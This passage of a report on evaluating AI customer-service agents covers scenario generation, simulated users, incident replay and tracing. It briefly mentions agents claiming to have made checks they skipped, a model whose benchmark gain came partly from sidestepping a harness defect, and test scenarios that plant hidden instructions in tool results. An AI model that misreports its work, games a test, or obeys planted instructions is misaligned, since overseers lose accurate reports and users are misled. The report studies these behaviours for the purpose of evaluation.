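4. A model searches the remaining traces for similar cases, and the reader accepts or rejects its suggestions. This continues until new traces stop revealing new kinds of failure or changing the existing ones.

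The main reason to read conversations before writing criteria is "criteria drift", where people change their idea of good work as they see more of it. In one of Husain and Shankar's examples, a support agent passes refunds to a human, as company policy requires. A reviewer might realise how frustrating customers find the process only after reading several conversations, all of which would have met criteria written beforehand. Husain and Shankar also keep models out of the initial reading, because a model might group repeated complaints about "lag" with general performance problems and hide a specific fault.

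The team builds automated graders only after that, and only for failures that persist once it has fixed obvious gaps in the prompt. For the kettle trial, the team would first find out how often the agent claims to have made checks it skipped. Error analysis and evaluation have taken 60% to 80% of development time on Husain and Shankar's own projects.

Companies that make monitoring tools reach a similar position for different reasons. Chase and Crowder (2026), in *You don't know what your agent will do until it's in production*, point out that customers can ask an agent for a refund in countless ways, and some will combine it with other requests, whereas an ordinary web shop leads them through a fixed series of buttons and forms. Braintrust's *How to build continuous evaluation for AI agents with trace classifications* (2026) adds that a curated test set covers only the failures its makers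 already knew about, and that live agents run into failures "that no curated test set predicted".

LangChain (Chase and Crowder's company) and Braintrust sell products for scoring live traces, and Husain and Shankar advertise their own paid course among their answers. The claim about curated sets is hard to dispute, since no finite set contains every possible request. But the value of live monitoring depends heavily on how many serious failures a good set would miss, which the claim doesn't establish.

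Husain and Shankar also differ from the toolmakers on how much a person should read. Chase and Crowder estimate that a reviewer can assess 50 to 100 traces an hour, so an agent with 1,000 requests a day would need 10 to 20 hours of review daily. They recommend running model judges on a sample of live traffic, with periodic human review. Braintrust offers ready-made labels for the customer's task and mood, and for any issues in the conversation. Husain and Shankar reject ready-made metrics as measures of quality, but accept them as a way to find traces worth reading.

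Error analysis is weakest on rare, serious failures. If an agent refunds the wrong person in one conversation out of 1,000, a random sample of 100 traces will miss it about 90% of the time. Husain and Shankar recommend targeted searches for rare failures, and they accept writing a check in advance when the team knows exactly what it wants, such as that the agent never mentions competitors. Braintrust concedes that pre-release tests catch known regressions, and that a live scorer cannot block a release because it runs after the release. It also advises treating a score as a reason to look at a trace rather than as a final judgment.

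### How far the views really differ

Most of these people mix methods. Anthropic suggests building the first suite from 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which is close to Husain and Shankar's approach. Husain and Shankar first judge whether the agent met the user's goal, then examine individual steps once they know which workflows fail most. They also prefer code to model judges for tests that run on every change. The toolmakers want curated datasets as well as live scoring. LangChain's *AI Agent Observability* (2026) advises adding production failures to a dataset so that the team catches regressions before users do. *AI agent evaluation*, from Arize, another monitoring company, recommends that teams assess both the final state and the path, without trying to specify every valid path.

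A result can be hard to interpret without the trace. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts a talk by Marius Buleandra, a member of Anthropic's technical staff. A newer model had beaten its predecessor by nine points on a data analysis test. Before reporting the gain, Buleandra read the transcripts and saw that the newer model kept limiting the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the test harness. Once Buleandra repaired the harness, much of the gain disappeared.

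Anthropic recommends writing evaluations for a planned feature before the agent can handle it, because this forces the team to agree on what success means. Husain and Shankar generally advise against this, because nobody can anticipate how a language model will fail. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they sound. The shop can decide in advance that money paid by gift card must go back to the gift card, but it can't list all the ways the agent might get this wrong.

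Views differ more on how to use judges. *AgentLens* gives a judge the whole session and asks it about broad qualities such as pleasantness. Husain and Shankar want a separate judge for each kind of failure, and would show it only the relevant parts of the trace because extra material can make its verdicts worse. Flynt would not use a judge for failures that a contract can define.

Six questions remain in dispute:

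1. Where should scenarios come from, and do they resemble real use?
2. How much of a run must a team record to explain a failure?
3. Should graders assess the result, the steps or both?
4. When should rules do the grading, and when should model judges?
5. Can a score that varies between identical runs decide a release?
6. Which failures do tests before release miss, and what can only live traffic reveal?

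## Where scenarios come from and whether they resemble real use

A test suite can predict how an agent will treat customers only if its scenarios resemble what customers do. If the shop's 40 refund scenarios all involve patient people who know their order number, a perfect score would be weak evidence of how the agent will handle a customer who writes "kettle broken, want money back" and answers every question in two words. Teams find scenarios in support tickets, interviews and real conversations, or have a language model write them, which is by far the cheapest method and also the most disputed.

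### Tickets, interviews and production conversations

Support tickets and bug reports are a natural starting point because each describes a failure that a developer can rebuild as a scenario. Anthropic's advice to begin with 20 to 50 tasks from real failures relies on records like these. However, a new agent has no tickets, and customers rarely report errors that benefit them, such as receiving $40 too much.

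Interviews can fill part of the gap. The team can ask support staff which requests take longest, which rules new colleagues get wrong and what customers forget to mention. Explyt drew some of the tasks in *AgentLens* from interviews with programmers. But people recall odd cases better than routine ones, and they describe requests more tidily than customers write them.

Production conversations show what customers actually ask, but there are usually too many to read and they contain personal data. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, reduced about 350,000 real transcripts to 500 scenarios at Dialpad, a business communications company:

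1. They grouped the transcripts by the purpose of the call, and a model listed the steps the human support worker took in each one.
2. A clustering algorithm put similar lists together, and a model wrote one typical workflow for each of the 858 clusters.
3. A model turned the workflows into instructions for an agent, including the tools to use and the limits to respect. Automated checks cut the 858 to 130, and domain experts kept 80.
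4. A model wrote 1,800 candidate scenarios from these instructions, with invented names, phone numbers and personalities.
5. GPT-5.5 generated a conversation for each candidate, another model rated the conversations, and the team kept the top 500 scenarios that GPT-5.5 had completed successfully.

The resulting scenarios are closer to real work than any a model would invent unaided. But filtering removed more than 90% of the clusters, and each filter favours orderly, solvable requests. Requiring GPT-5.5 to succeed removes very hard scenarios as well as broken ones. The final set therefore shows what kinds of work customers bring, but not how often each kind comes up or goes badly.

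### Generation from tool specifications alone

A team with no conversations to draw scenarios from can use the description of its agent's tools instead. *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) describes a system, built at Apple, that generates scenarios from that description only. The system reads specifications in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for presenting tools to agents. For the shop's refund tool, the specification might contain a name, a one-sentence explanation, and three parameters: order number, amount and payment method.

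Generation has four stages:

1. A model expands each terse description into a fuller one that covers what the tool does, what its required parameters mean, and who would use it for what.
2. A model writes scenarios, some simple and some that combine several tools. Each has a user request and an ordered list of the expected tool calls with their values.
3. A model invents a plausible result for every expected call, such as an order record for a $40 kettle.
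4. Where a scenario has enough substance, a model splits it into several turns, and later requests refer to details in the invented results.

Agent Seer produces the scenarios but doesn't run them. A separate test framework gives the agent the request and returns the invented results when the agent calls tools, so the test doesn't need a working shop. The framework then compares the agent's calls with the expected list.

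Karumuri and colleagues generated 337 scenarios from seven public specifications. Only 54 of them (16%) expanded into several turns. A model judge gave the tool calls an average of 0.911 out of 1 for correctness, and a judge from a different model family gave nearly the same average. Under both judges, the most common flaw was a wrong value in a tool call, which affected 240 of the 391 records the first judge scored. This is a serious flaw in a test because agents are graded against the expected calls. If the expected call refunds $45 for a $40 kettle, an agent that correctly refunds $40 will fail.

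The judges assessed whether the scenarios were correct and coherent, but nobody compared them with real requests. A tool specification also omits most of what makes refunds difficult. It shows that the refund tool accepts an amount and a payment method, but not that the shop stops giving refunds after 30 days. Scenarios built from tool specifications are useful for checking that a new agent can operate its tools, but much less useful for checking its decisions.

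### Edge cases from policy rules and a database

*EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) adds the company's policy and records, which a tool specification lacks. The method, developed at SAP, produces requests that challenge the rules. In one example, a customer asks to exchange a delivered water bottle for a hoodie. The policy forbids exchanges between product types, so the agent should verify the customer's identity and then decline.

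The method first has a model extract separate rules from the policy document and keeps the five most important. It then builds each case in five stages:

1. It links tools whose outputs can serve as inputs to other tools, and a model picks a workflow that the policy allows. This may be one call, a chain or a branching sequence.
2. It chooses which rules the request will challenge. Five rules give 32 combinations, including the empty one, which is an ordinary request. A model removes combinations that contradict each other.
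3. An agent that writes database queries looks for records that fit. For a late refund request, it needs an order delivered more than 30 days ago. If it finds nothing, the method picks another workflow and combination.
4. A model writes the customer's request with the real order number and dates, along with statements that a correct run must satisfy.
5. Two checks decide whether to keep the case. One queries the database to confirm that the records and facts behind the scenario exist. The other confirms that the correct response is possible with the available tools and data. A case that fails either check is discarded.

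The check still allows a customer to make a false claim, such as that the kettle arrived last week when the database records its arrival in March, as long as the mismatch is deliberate. When the expected outcome is a refusal, the data must also support the reason for refusing. Otherwise, a generated case could treat a refusal as correct when the shop owes the customer a refund.

The two checks can't detect a misread rule. If the model reads "30 days from delivery" as "30 days from purchase", the answer key can be wrong even if every record is real. A person who knows the policy should therefore review the extracted rules.

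To support the method, Abichandani and colleagues generated 15 tasks per benchmark and trained models on successful runs. On ten human-written airline tasks, one small model's average progress score rose from 0.26 to 0.37. This suggests that the generated tasks contain useful material, but the test is small and doesn't measure how closely they resemble what customers ask or how many faults they would catch before a release.

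### A refund scenario in full

The table shows a complete scenario for the shop's agent, built around one rule that the customer would like to avoid.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Date | 20 May, fixed for every trial |
| Records | Maya Ortiz's order 7315, delivered 8 May: a kettle ($40) and a toaster ($30). She paid $50 by gift card and $20 by bank card. No earlier refunds. |
| Policy | Refund damaged goods within 30 days of delivery, after an identity check. Money goes back to the gift card first, up to the amount paid with it. |
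| Customer's goal | Get the money back for the kettle, preferably on the bank card |
| Opening message | "kettle came broken, i want my money back on my card" |
| Hidden facts | Email address and order number, given only when asked. The toaster works, and she wants to keep it. |
| Persona | In a hurry, writes short messages, annoyed by repeated questions |
| Stopping rule | She accepts the gift card if the agent explains the rule. She leaves once the agent has confirmed or refused a refund, if it asks the same question three times, or after ten turns. |
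| Correct outcome | One refund of $40 to the gift card, for the kettle only |
| Forbidden | Any refund before the identity check, and any payment to the bank card |

Database queries can confirm that order 7315 belongs to Ortiz, that the payments add up to $70 and that the gift card is still active. The scenario is solvable because the refund tool can issue refunds to gift cards and only 12 days have passed. Without the line about accepting the gift card, the simulated customer might turn down the refund in some trials, and the grader would fail an agent that had done everything right.

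Changing one record creates a second scenario. If the delivery date is 8 April, 42 days have passed, and the correct outcome is a polite refusal with no refund.

People should still check scenarios that pass the automatic tests. For *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026), at least two annotators independently reviewed every scenario together with traces from three agents, and a scenario stayed only if both approved it. When they rejected one, the team corrected the instructions that had generated it to keep later scenarios from repeating the mistake. The team also removed scenarios with several equally valid paths, because its answer key contained a single sequence of calls. This makes grading more stable but excludes situations that are ordinary in customer service. The Ortiz scenario can allow several valid paths because its answer key is the final refund, along with a few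 things the agent must not do.

### How a simulated user works

A simulated user is a model given the customer's part of the scenario as its instructions. At each turn it receives the conversation so far and writes the customer's next message. It should not have access to the correct outcome, because it might steer the agent towards that outcome. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) builds its simulated users from a profile, a goal and the information available to the customer. These users can also look things up or click through a website, as Ortiz would to find her order number.

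The facts a simulated user withholds determine how much work the agent has to do. If the simulated Ortiz gives her email address, order number and item in the first message, the trial never tests whether the agent asks for them. Stopping rules are just as important. In τ-bench, a widely used customer-service benchmark and the predecessor of τ²-bench, the simulated user ends the conversation only when its assigned goal is satisfied, whereas a real customer can give up before then.

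Lu and colleagues measure realism by having a model judge whether each message from the simulated user fits its assigned profile, goal and knowledge. This only tests whether the simulated user followed its script, so somebody still has to run the same agent with people to find out whether the script resembles how real customers behave.

### Simulated users compared with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested one GPT-5.2-based agent with 451 people and 31 simulated users on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as simulated users, and the highest rate was 77.8%.

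The simulated users made the conversations easier. People sent very short messages in 29% of turns, while GPT-4o did so in 1%. GPT-4o used polite language in 49% of turns, compared with 15% for people. Simulated users also tended to give complete details at the start and to change approach without comment in situations where people complained. Models also rated the conversations more favourably than people did, particularly on how human the agent seemed.

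Simulations can underestimate an agent's success as well as overestimate it. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with nine groups of real users, most with about 40 people, across the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person completed four of 18 retail tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o. The researchers had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how many of five simulated runs succeeded. On tasks that failed in all five simulated runs, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded with only 39% of them.

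Part of the gap on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers selected them. The agent probably had some bad luck on any task it failed five times out of five, so it would tend to do better on a rerun with any user. Luck does not explain the fall from 60% to 39%, because the agent averaged about 68% in simulation across all 115 retail tasks, and reruns should drift up towards that average.

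The gap also varied by dialect. With six equally spaced levels, the simulated average is 50% by construction. Speakers of Standard American English averaged 50.6%, but speakers of African American Vernacular English averaged 39.4%. A shop that relied on simulation could miss that its agent serves some customers much worse than others.

An important limitation of both experiments is that the people were paid to play a part. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and attributed the failure to the user in 62% of the human conversations and 40% of the simulated ones. Some of the user failures in the human conversations may reflect real confusion that simulation misses. Others may come from participants who overlooked a line in their instructions, which real customers don't have. Role-playing could therefore make the human success rate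 look lower than it would be with real customers.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) avoids role-playing by using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, of whom 793 paid. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a model the real exchange so far and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages in the same way. The real and simulated messages were similar for customers who eventually bought. For those who did not, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Real customers said they were busy and stopped replying, while simulated ones asked about the price.

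Most customers claiming a refund are more determined than those buying a service, but some give up after the third question. Tests in which simulated customers never leave would miss this.

### Whether better simulated users close the gap

Telling a model to behave more like a person has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some features became more human-like, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. When Chen told simulated customers that they could lose interest, the wrong ones often did, which made buyers too reluctant.

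Real conversations seem to be a better guide for simulating users than a written description. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a method in which a model repeatedly edits a program that writes personas. The method favours versions of the program whose simulated conversations resemble human ones in features such as message length and pushback. It also favours variety, so that the simulated users don't all become angry in the same way. In a blind test with 87 conversations, annotators judged these simulated users to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the default simulated user.

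Conversations can sound human and still produce the wrong success rate, so the researchers also trained one agent on the default conversations and another on a mixture that included the new ones. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the agent trained on default conversations succeeded 29.5% of the time and the agent trained on the mixture 36.4%. The gain is 23% in relative terms but only about seven percentage points. If each agent had half the chats, the difference is little more than one standard error by a rough calculation, so it could easily be due to chance. The agent trained on the mixture also had a lower rate of unwanted actions, 10.2% compared with 18.6%.

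The simulated user can also be a model trained on customer conversations. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) reports that small models trained this way for technical support did well on realism, while a prompted GPT-4o-mini scored very low. Zhou and colleagues had less success with four ready-made models trained to imitate users or human behaviour, probably because imitating one company's customers is easier than imitating people in general.

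A simulated user that lowers an agent's success rate is not necessarily more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that simulated users trained on real conversations lowered AI assistants' scores and exposed weaknesses that cooperative simulated users had hidden. Zhou and colleagues also recorded low success rates with a simulated user of this type, but they attribute them to its poor grasp of the task. For example, it sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

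These experiments show that a success rate measured with simulated users is not a reliable estimate of success with people. The error can be ten points or more in either direction. Simulation may still help in choosing between two versions, since an error that affects both equally cancels out.

A simulated user's unrealistic behavior often won't affect both versions of an agent equally. Suppose the shop tests its shortened prompt line with simulated customers who volunteer "just the kettle, so $40". The agent gets the amount right with either prompt, and the fault appears only when real customers answer "yes". Simulated users are least trustworthy for testing changes to how an agent asks questions, handles confusion or calms people down. Results also depend on which model simulates the user. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model, the agent's success rate on the retail tasks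 ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A team that upgrades its simulated user between two releases could mistake the resulting change in success rate for a better or worse agent.

### Turning an incident into a permanent test

Replaying a recorded incident requires no simulated customer, because the conversation has already happened. Chawla and Koul's system, Chronicle, records failed runs and treats each model call, tool call and routing decision as a *boundary*. It can replay a run in two ways. In a full replay, every boundary returns its saved output. In a *cut-point replay*, the developer picks some boundaries to run live with new code, and the rest return their saved outputs.

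The test for the refund incident is a cut-point replay, which takes the faulty request, with the order number as the amount, from the record and runs the current refund tool live. Chawla and Koul replayed all six of their recorded failures in full 20 times, and every repetition was identical. This result is reassuring about the mechanism but unsurprising, because the simulated models returned fixed responses.

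In a more demanding experiment, Chawla and Koul made 192 small alterations to the corrected tools, such as reversing a comparison, to see whether the replays would detect them. The cut-point tests detected 51. Another 110 made no difference for the recorded input, so no test based on these recordings could have detected them. The remaining 31 changed only details that the tests don't check. None of the undetected alterations let the recorded unsafe action through. When every boundary returned its saved output, the tests detected nothing because the tool's code never ran.

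A recording covers only one input, so a weak correction can also pass. In the refund incident, the weak correction is a fixed cap on the amount, which stops a refund of $7,315 on order 7315. If the agent made the same mistake of using the order number as the refund amount on an order numbered 85, it would produce an $85 refund, which might fit under the cap.

Recorded responses can't show how an agent would act with a new model or an edited prompt. To test a new model, a developer can run it live at one point in the record and inspect its next action, much as Chen did with simulated customers. But if the new model asks which item is broken, where the old one requested a refund, the record contains no answer because the customer was never asked. Chronicle stops with an error if the agent reaches a recorded boundary more or fewer times than before, but it doesn't detect a change of order that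 leaves the counts the same.

### Balance, coverage and saturation

A suite can be realistic and still reward the wrong behaviour. If 36 of the shop's 40 scenarios call for a refund, an agent that refunds everyone scores 90%. The shop needs enough scenarios that call for a refusal to expose this, and it should report those results separately. Pairs such as the two Ortiz scenarios work well because only the delivery date differs, so an agent can't pass both without checking the date.

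Some scenarios should also include faulty or unexpected tool results. In 182 of their 580 scenarios, Naik and colleagues altered the tool results, for example by returning errors, incomplete data, several matching records or hidden instructions to the agent. Such cases are probably much rarer in live use. A deliberately balanced suite is good at finding faults, but the team can't use its average score to estimate everyday success without weighting each kind of case by how often it occurs.

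Coverage measures how much of an agent's expected behaviour the scenarios exercise. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) rewrites an agent's instructions as rules that pair conditions with required actions. For the shop, one rule might be "when the customer paid by gift card, the agent shall refund the gift card first". A run covers this rule only if a gift-card payment comes up, whether the agent then follows the rule or breaks it. On SkillsBench, a benchmark for written agent instructions, runs from five combinations of agent and model covered only 39% to 46% of the rules on average. A model labelled whether each rule was covered, and it agreed with people in about 89% of sampled cases.

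Lu and colleagues measure coverage by how evenly the agent's calls spread across its tools and how much the order of those calls varies. This can reveal that no scenario uses the cancellation tool. But an even spread is a poor target for a refund agent, which should look up an order in nearly every conversation. An agent that calls tools at random would also score well.

When an agent passes every scenario, the suite is saturated, but the agent may still fail in real use. Even if the shop had drawn its 40 scenarios at random from real requests, 40 passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Scenarios chosen by hand don't support such an estimate, because they aren't a random sample of real requests.

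The search for new kinds of failure can stop finding any in the same way. If 100 randomly chosen conversations reveal no new kinds, unseen ones could still affect up to 3% of conversations, or 30 a day for an agent that has 1,000 conversations daily.

### What would settle whether synthetic suites suffice

A synthetic suite is good enough for a release decision if it leads to the same choice between versions that real use would. To test this, Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026) propose in *SynAE* running several agents on both real and synthetic tasks and checking whether the success rates and rankings agree, in addition to comparing the wording and tool calls. They developed the method with public benchmarks in place of real company data. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compared five language models that answer questions from documents. Their ranking on synthetic questions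 often differed from their ranking on human-written ones and was sometimes close to reversed. With only five models, though, small differences between a few scores can change the ranking.

Live results would be stronger evidence. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) describes a test of simulated users against 55 past experiments on real users of a food recommendation service. The researchers created a simulated user for each participant, using only information from before the experiment, and compared the simulated results with the real ones. A company could do the same with a support agent if it has kept the agent's old versions.

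The shop could rerun the suite on the versions before and after each of its last 30 changes and compare the results with later complaints and corrected refunds. It could also follow a suggestion from Zhou and colleagues and have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, to check whether the same version still does better. Past releases alone would make the suite look better than it is, because changes the suite blocked never reached customers, and nobody knows whether blocking them was right. The shop should therefore also have people try some of the blocked versions, with a test database and no real money.

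## How much of a run must be recorded to explain a failure

When a scenario fails, the trace is the team's main evidence of the cause. Some traces record every word that passed between the model and its tools, while others record little more than the names of the steps and whether each one finished. Several experiments from 2026 removed evidence from traces and measured how much harder the failures became to explain.

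### How tracing works

A trace consists of spans. Each span records one operation, such as a model call, a tool call or the whole agent run. It includes the operation's start time, end time and status, along with its own identifier and that of its *parent*, the operation that started it. Software uses these identifiers to rebuild the run as a tree. If the refund agent calls the payment tool once and the tool tries three times to reach the bank, the three attempts appear under that one call, so an engineer can see that the agent asked for only one refund.

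Spans come from instrumentation, which is code that records each operation as it happens. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes two ways to do this. Most systems place wrappers or callbacks inside the agent's own software, where they can directly access what the model received. Others intercept traffic at a boundary, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools. Interception works even when a team can't modify the agent, but connecting each intercepted request to the step that caused it requires extra information. The survey found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, results and timings, but fewer keep an agent's stated reasoning, its permissions, or the links between agents that work together.

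### A refund to the wrong card

Suppose the shop's agent fails the scenario with Maya Ortiz, who paid for order 7315 with $50 from a gift card and $20 from a bank card. The shop's policy is to refund the gift card first. The trace below leaves out the identity check and the model calls that requested the two lookups.

| Span | Parent | Operation | Input or arguments | Output or result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
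| 1 | None | Agent run, version 12 | Ortiz's request | Ended normally |
| 2 | 1 | Tool call: look up order | Order 7315 | Kettle $40, toaster $30; $50 by gift card, $20 by bank card |
| 3 | 1 | Tool call: fetch policy | "damaged goods" | The full refund policy, with the gift-card rule in the last paragraph |
| 4 | 1 | Model call | The conversation, the order record and the first half of the policy | A request to refund $40 to the bank card |
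| 5 | 1 | Tool call: refund | Order 7315, $40, bank card | Refund accepted |
| 6 | 1 | Model call | The same text and the refund result | "Your $40 is on its way to your card." |

No span has an error, and the closing message is true. The trial fails only because the database holds a refund to the wrong card. The policy tool returned the gift-card rule in span 3, but the rule is missing from the model's input in span 4. The harness had cut the policy short to save tokens, so it is the harness that needs to be fixed.

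Without the input of span 4, an engineer would see a lookup that returned the rule, followed by a request that broke it, and could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the policy. The engineer might then add the gift-card rule to the system prompt. The scenario would pass, but every other rule in the second half of the policy would still be missing.

### What the standards record by default

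OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for traces, so that one company's software can read traces recorded by another company's software. Its *semantic conventions* give each field a standard name and meaning. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model and tool calls, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agent runs. The table matches the main fields in both documents to questions about Ortiz's refund.

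| Field | Question it answers | In the default record? |
|---|---|---|
| Parent link and times | What started this operation, and when did it run? | Yes |
| Model input | Did the model receive the gift-card rule? | No |
| Model output | Did the model choose the bank card? | No |
| Tool name | Did the agent fetch the policy at all? | Yes |
| Tool arguments | Which order, amount and card did the agent send? | No |
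| Tool result | Did the policy tool return the whole policy? | No |
| Error type | Did an operation fail, and how? | Yes, if one failed |
| Model and agent versions | Which version produced the fault? | Yes, where available |
| Token counts | How much text did the model process, and at what cost? | Yes |

With the default record, an engineer would see a policy lookup, a model call and a refund, all successful. Every field that could explain why the refund went to the wrong card is off unless the team turns it on. OpenTelemetry chose this default because messages are often large and sensitive. Some products, such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library, also leave content capture off until a developer enables it.

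OpenInference is a related set of conventions and recording tools for AI applications. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) describes it as extending OpenTelemetry to trace model calls, retrieved documents and the use of external tools. But the installed library may not record every message the format has room for. Whichever standard a team uses, it should run one scenario and check that the stored trace contains the prompt, tool arguments and results.

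The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI are also still changing. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model provider. Release 1.38 added a standard event for evaluation results, so a pipeline can store a grader's score with the trace. In June 2026 the project moved these conventions to their own repository. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they still had "Development" status there, with no official release as of 21 August.

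Older tracing libraries are supposed to keep using the old field names until a developer opts in to the new ones, so two tools in one pipeline may use different names for the same field. A grader that searches for the new name could then report a step as missing even though it happened. Teams should therefore rerun the graders on a few traces with known verdicts whenever they upgrade the tracing library.

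### Removing evidence from real failures

Failure attribution means finding which component caused a failure and at which step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark for this task. It contains 220 failed runs from two multi-agent systems and one single-agent coding system. The tasks include research questions, web searches and software repairs.

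Experts labelled the responsible component and the decisive step in each run, which they defined as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through, the label goes to the fact-checking agent, because the run was recoverable until that check failed.

Chen and colleagues then had an AI agent diagnose the failures with different parts of the trace removed. The diagnosing agent could search the trace and also received the correct result for the task. "Metadata" in the table means the configuration, tools, design and code of the system under test.

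| Evidence available | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without inputs or metadata | 54% | 17% |

The full trace led to the right step in about 67 of the 220 failures, compared with about 37 when both inputs and metadata were missing. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 76% improvement, which is the relative gain; the absolute gain is 13 percentage points. Inputs mattered more than metadata. Finding the responsible component depended less on either, probably because the outputs often show which component went wrong. But a component may act a dozen times in one run, so an engineer who knows only which component failed may still have a lot to read.

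An earlier benchmark, Who&When, provides only each agent's outputs. Chen and colleagues examined its 184 failures and judged that in at least 21% of them, developers could not reliably find the cause from outputs alone. In earlier tests on Who&When, the right step was found about 13% of the time, compared with 16% when Chen and colleagues reduced their own TraceElephant traces to outputs and used the simplest diagnostic method. Because these similar results come from separate sets of failures, the effect of missing inputs is less likely to be peculiar to TraceElephant.

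The diagnosing agent did slightly better when it could also rerun the system from a suspected step and test alternatives. Its accuracy in identifying the faulty step rose from 30% to 33%, which is only about six more failures diagnosed correctly. Replay may well be more useful to a person with a specific theory to test, but this experiment provides little evidence either way.

### Detecting a fault without locating it

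Zhu and Pu took a more controlled approach and inserted the faults themselves, so that they knew exactly where each one began. Their artificial workflows update a record, such as an order or a support ticket. Each fault develops in four stages:

1. One component chooses a reference to the wrong record. The reference is valid, so nothing fails yet.
2. The workflow continues through several normal steps.
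3. Another component looks up the reference and retrieves the wrong record.
4. The update succeeds on that record, and a final check reports a mismatch.

In the shop's case, an early step might choose the label "latest order" when Ortiz means order 7315. The refund tool would later refund whichever order that label points to, so the mistake would become visible in the refund, several steps after its cause.

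Zhu and Pu had five recent models diagnose 216 traces with faults and 96 without. With full traces, the models detected nearly every fault and located its origin 34% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. They were also given three reduced views, which kept information such as step names, links and statuses but left out the chosen reference. With these views, the models still detected nearly every fault, scoring at least 99.5% on a measure that combines recall and precision, but they located the origin at most 0.5% of the time. They almost always blamed the update to the wrong record instead.

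The collapse is largely a result of how Zhu and Pu built the faults. They put the decisive evidence, the wrong reference, in a field that the reduced views hide. They also made the faults in pairs that differ only in which component chose the reference. When they hid only that field, the two traces in a pair became identical, so no method could have told them apart. The experiment shows that a trace can be good enough to detect a failure but useless for locating its origin, though it can't show how often this happens in real failures.

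The two reduced views with "OpenTelemetry-compatible" and "OpenInference-compatible" in their names use the same small set of fields, which Zhu and Pu selected. A team that turns on OpenTelemetry's optional messages and tool arguments would record much more. The result therefore shows the risk of recording too little, but it is weak evidence of what either standard can record.

Zhu and Pu's test on 218 of the TraceElephant failures is more informative, because nobody designed those failures to depend on a particular field. The five models found the decisive step 10% to 24% of the time with the inputs, outputs and tool results present, and never with all of them blanked out. Most privacy filters remove less than this.

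More evidence did not always help. One model, Qwen 3.7 Max, located 40% of the artificial faults with full traces, but at least 86% with only four kinds of field, including the chosen reference and the list of what each reference meant. The other details had apparently drawn it towards later events. A team can therefore record everything but give a diagnosing model only part of it. Zhu and Pu knew what kind of fault they were looking for, but an engineer usually doesn't, which makes it difficult to choose that part.

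Missing evidence can also lead models to give false explanations confidently. In another test, Zhu and Pu used traces that fitted two origins of a failure equally well and told the models to say when the evidence was insufficient. Claude Opus 5 still named a single origin in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. Prompting the models to rule out other explanations first reduced GPT-5.5's rate to 39% but had no effect on DeepSeek or Qwen. For a team that uses a model to read its traces, a wrong diagnosis could be worse than none, since an engineer might spend a day repairing a component that works.

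### Faults behind a correct answer

Some runs contain faults even though the final answer passes. *BTS-AgentBench* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tests agents that answer questions about sensor readings from buildings and heating systems. The simulated user often leaves out a detail such as the time, later changes the request, and then asks for the evidence. Code checks the agent's tool calls and its answer at each stage.

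The check on the final answer alone found a fault in only 93 of 216 failed runs (43%). The linked records of tool calls, results and earlier answers revealed at least one additional fault in 202 of them (94%). For example, in some tasks the agent must identify the sensor with the highest readings in a given month and then answer a question about the quality of that sensor's data. The agent checked a different sensor's data in 28 of the 40 failed runs of this kind, and in none of the 41 that passed.

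The final answers would rarely have exposed a mix-up like this. Across 1,103 quality checks, the recorded tool arguments always included the sensor's identifier, but only 106 final answers did. A default OpenTelemetry record would include the name of the quality-checking tool but not the sensor.

The 94% figure is less striking than it looks, because a run counts as failed if it breaks any one of the required checks. The 123 runs with a good final answer are in the sample only because the linked records revealed a fault. In a separate review, two people read 31 of the failed runs without seeing the verdicts, and both considered the answer acceptable in 30 of them. People can disagree about whether such runs should fail, but they won't see the fault if the trace has no tool arguments.

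### Scores that traces overturned

Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* and concluded that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system. Three cases show which parts of a trace can reveal where a failure began.

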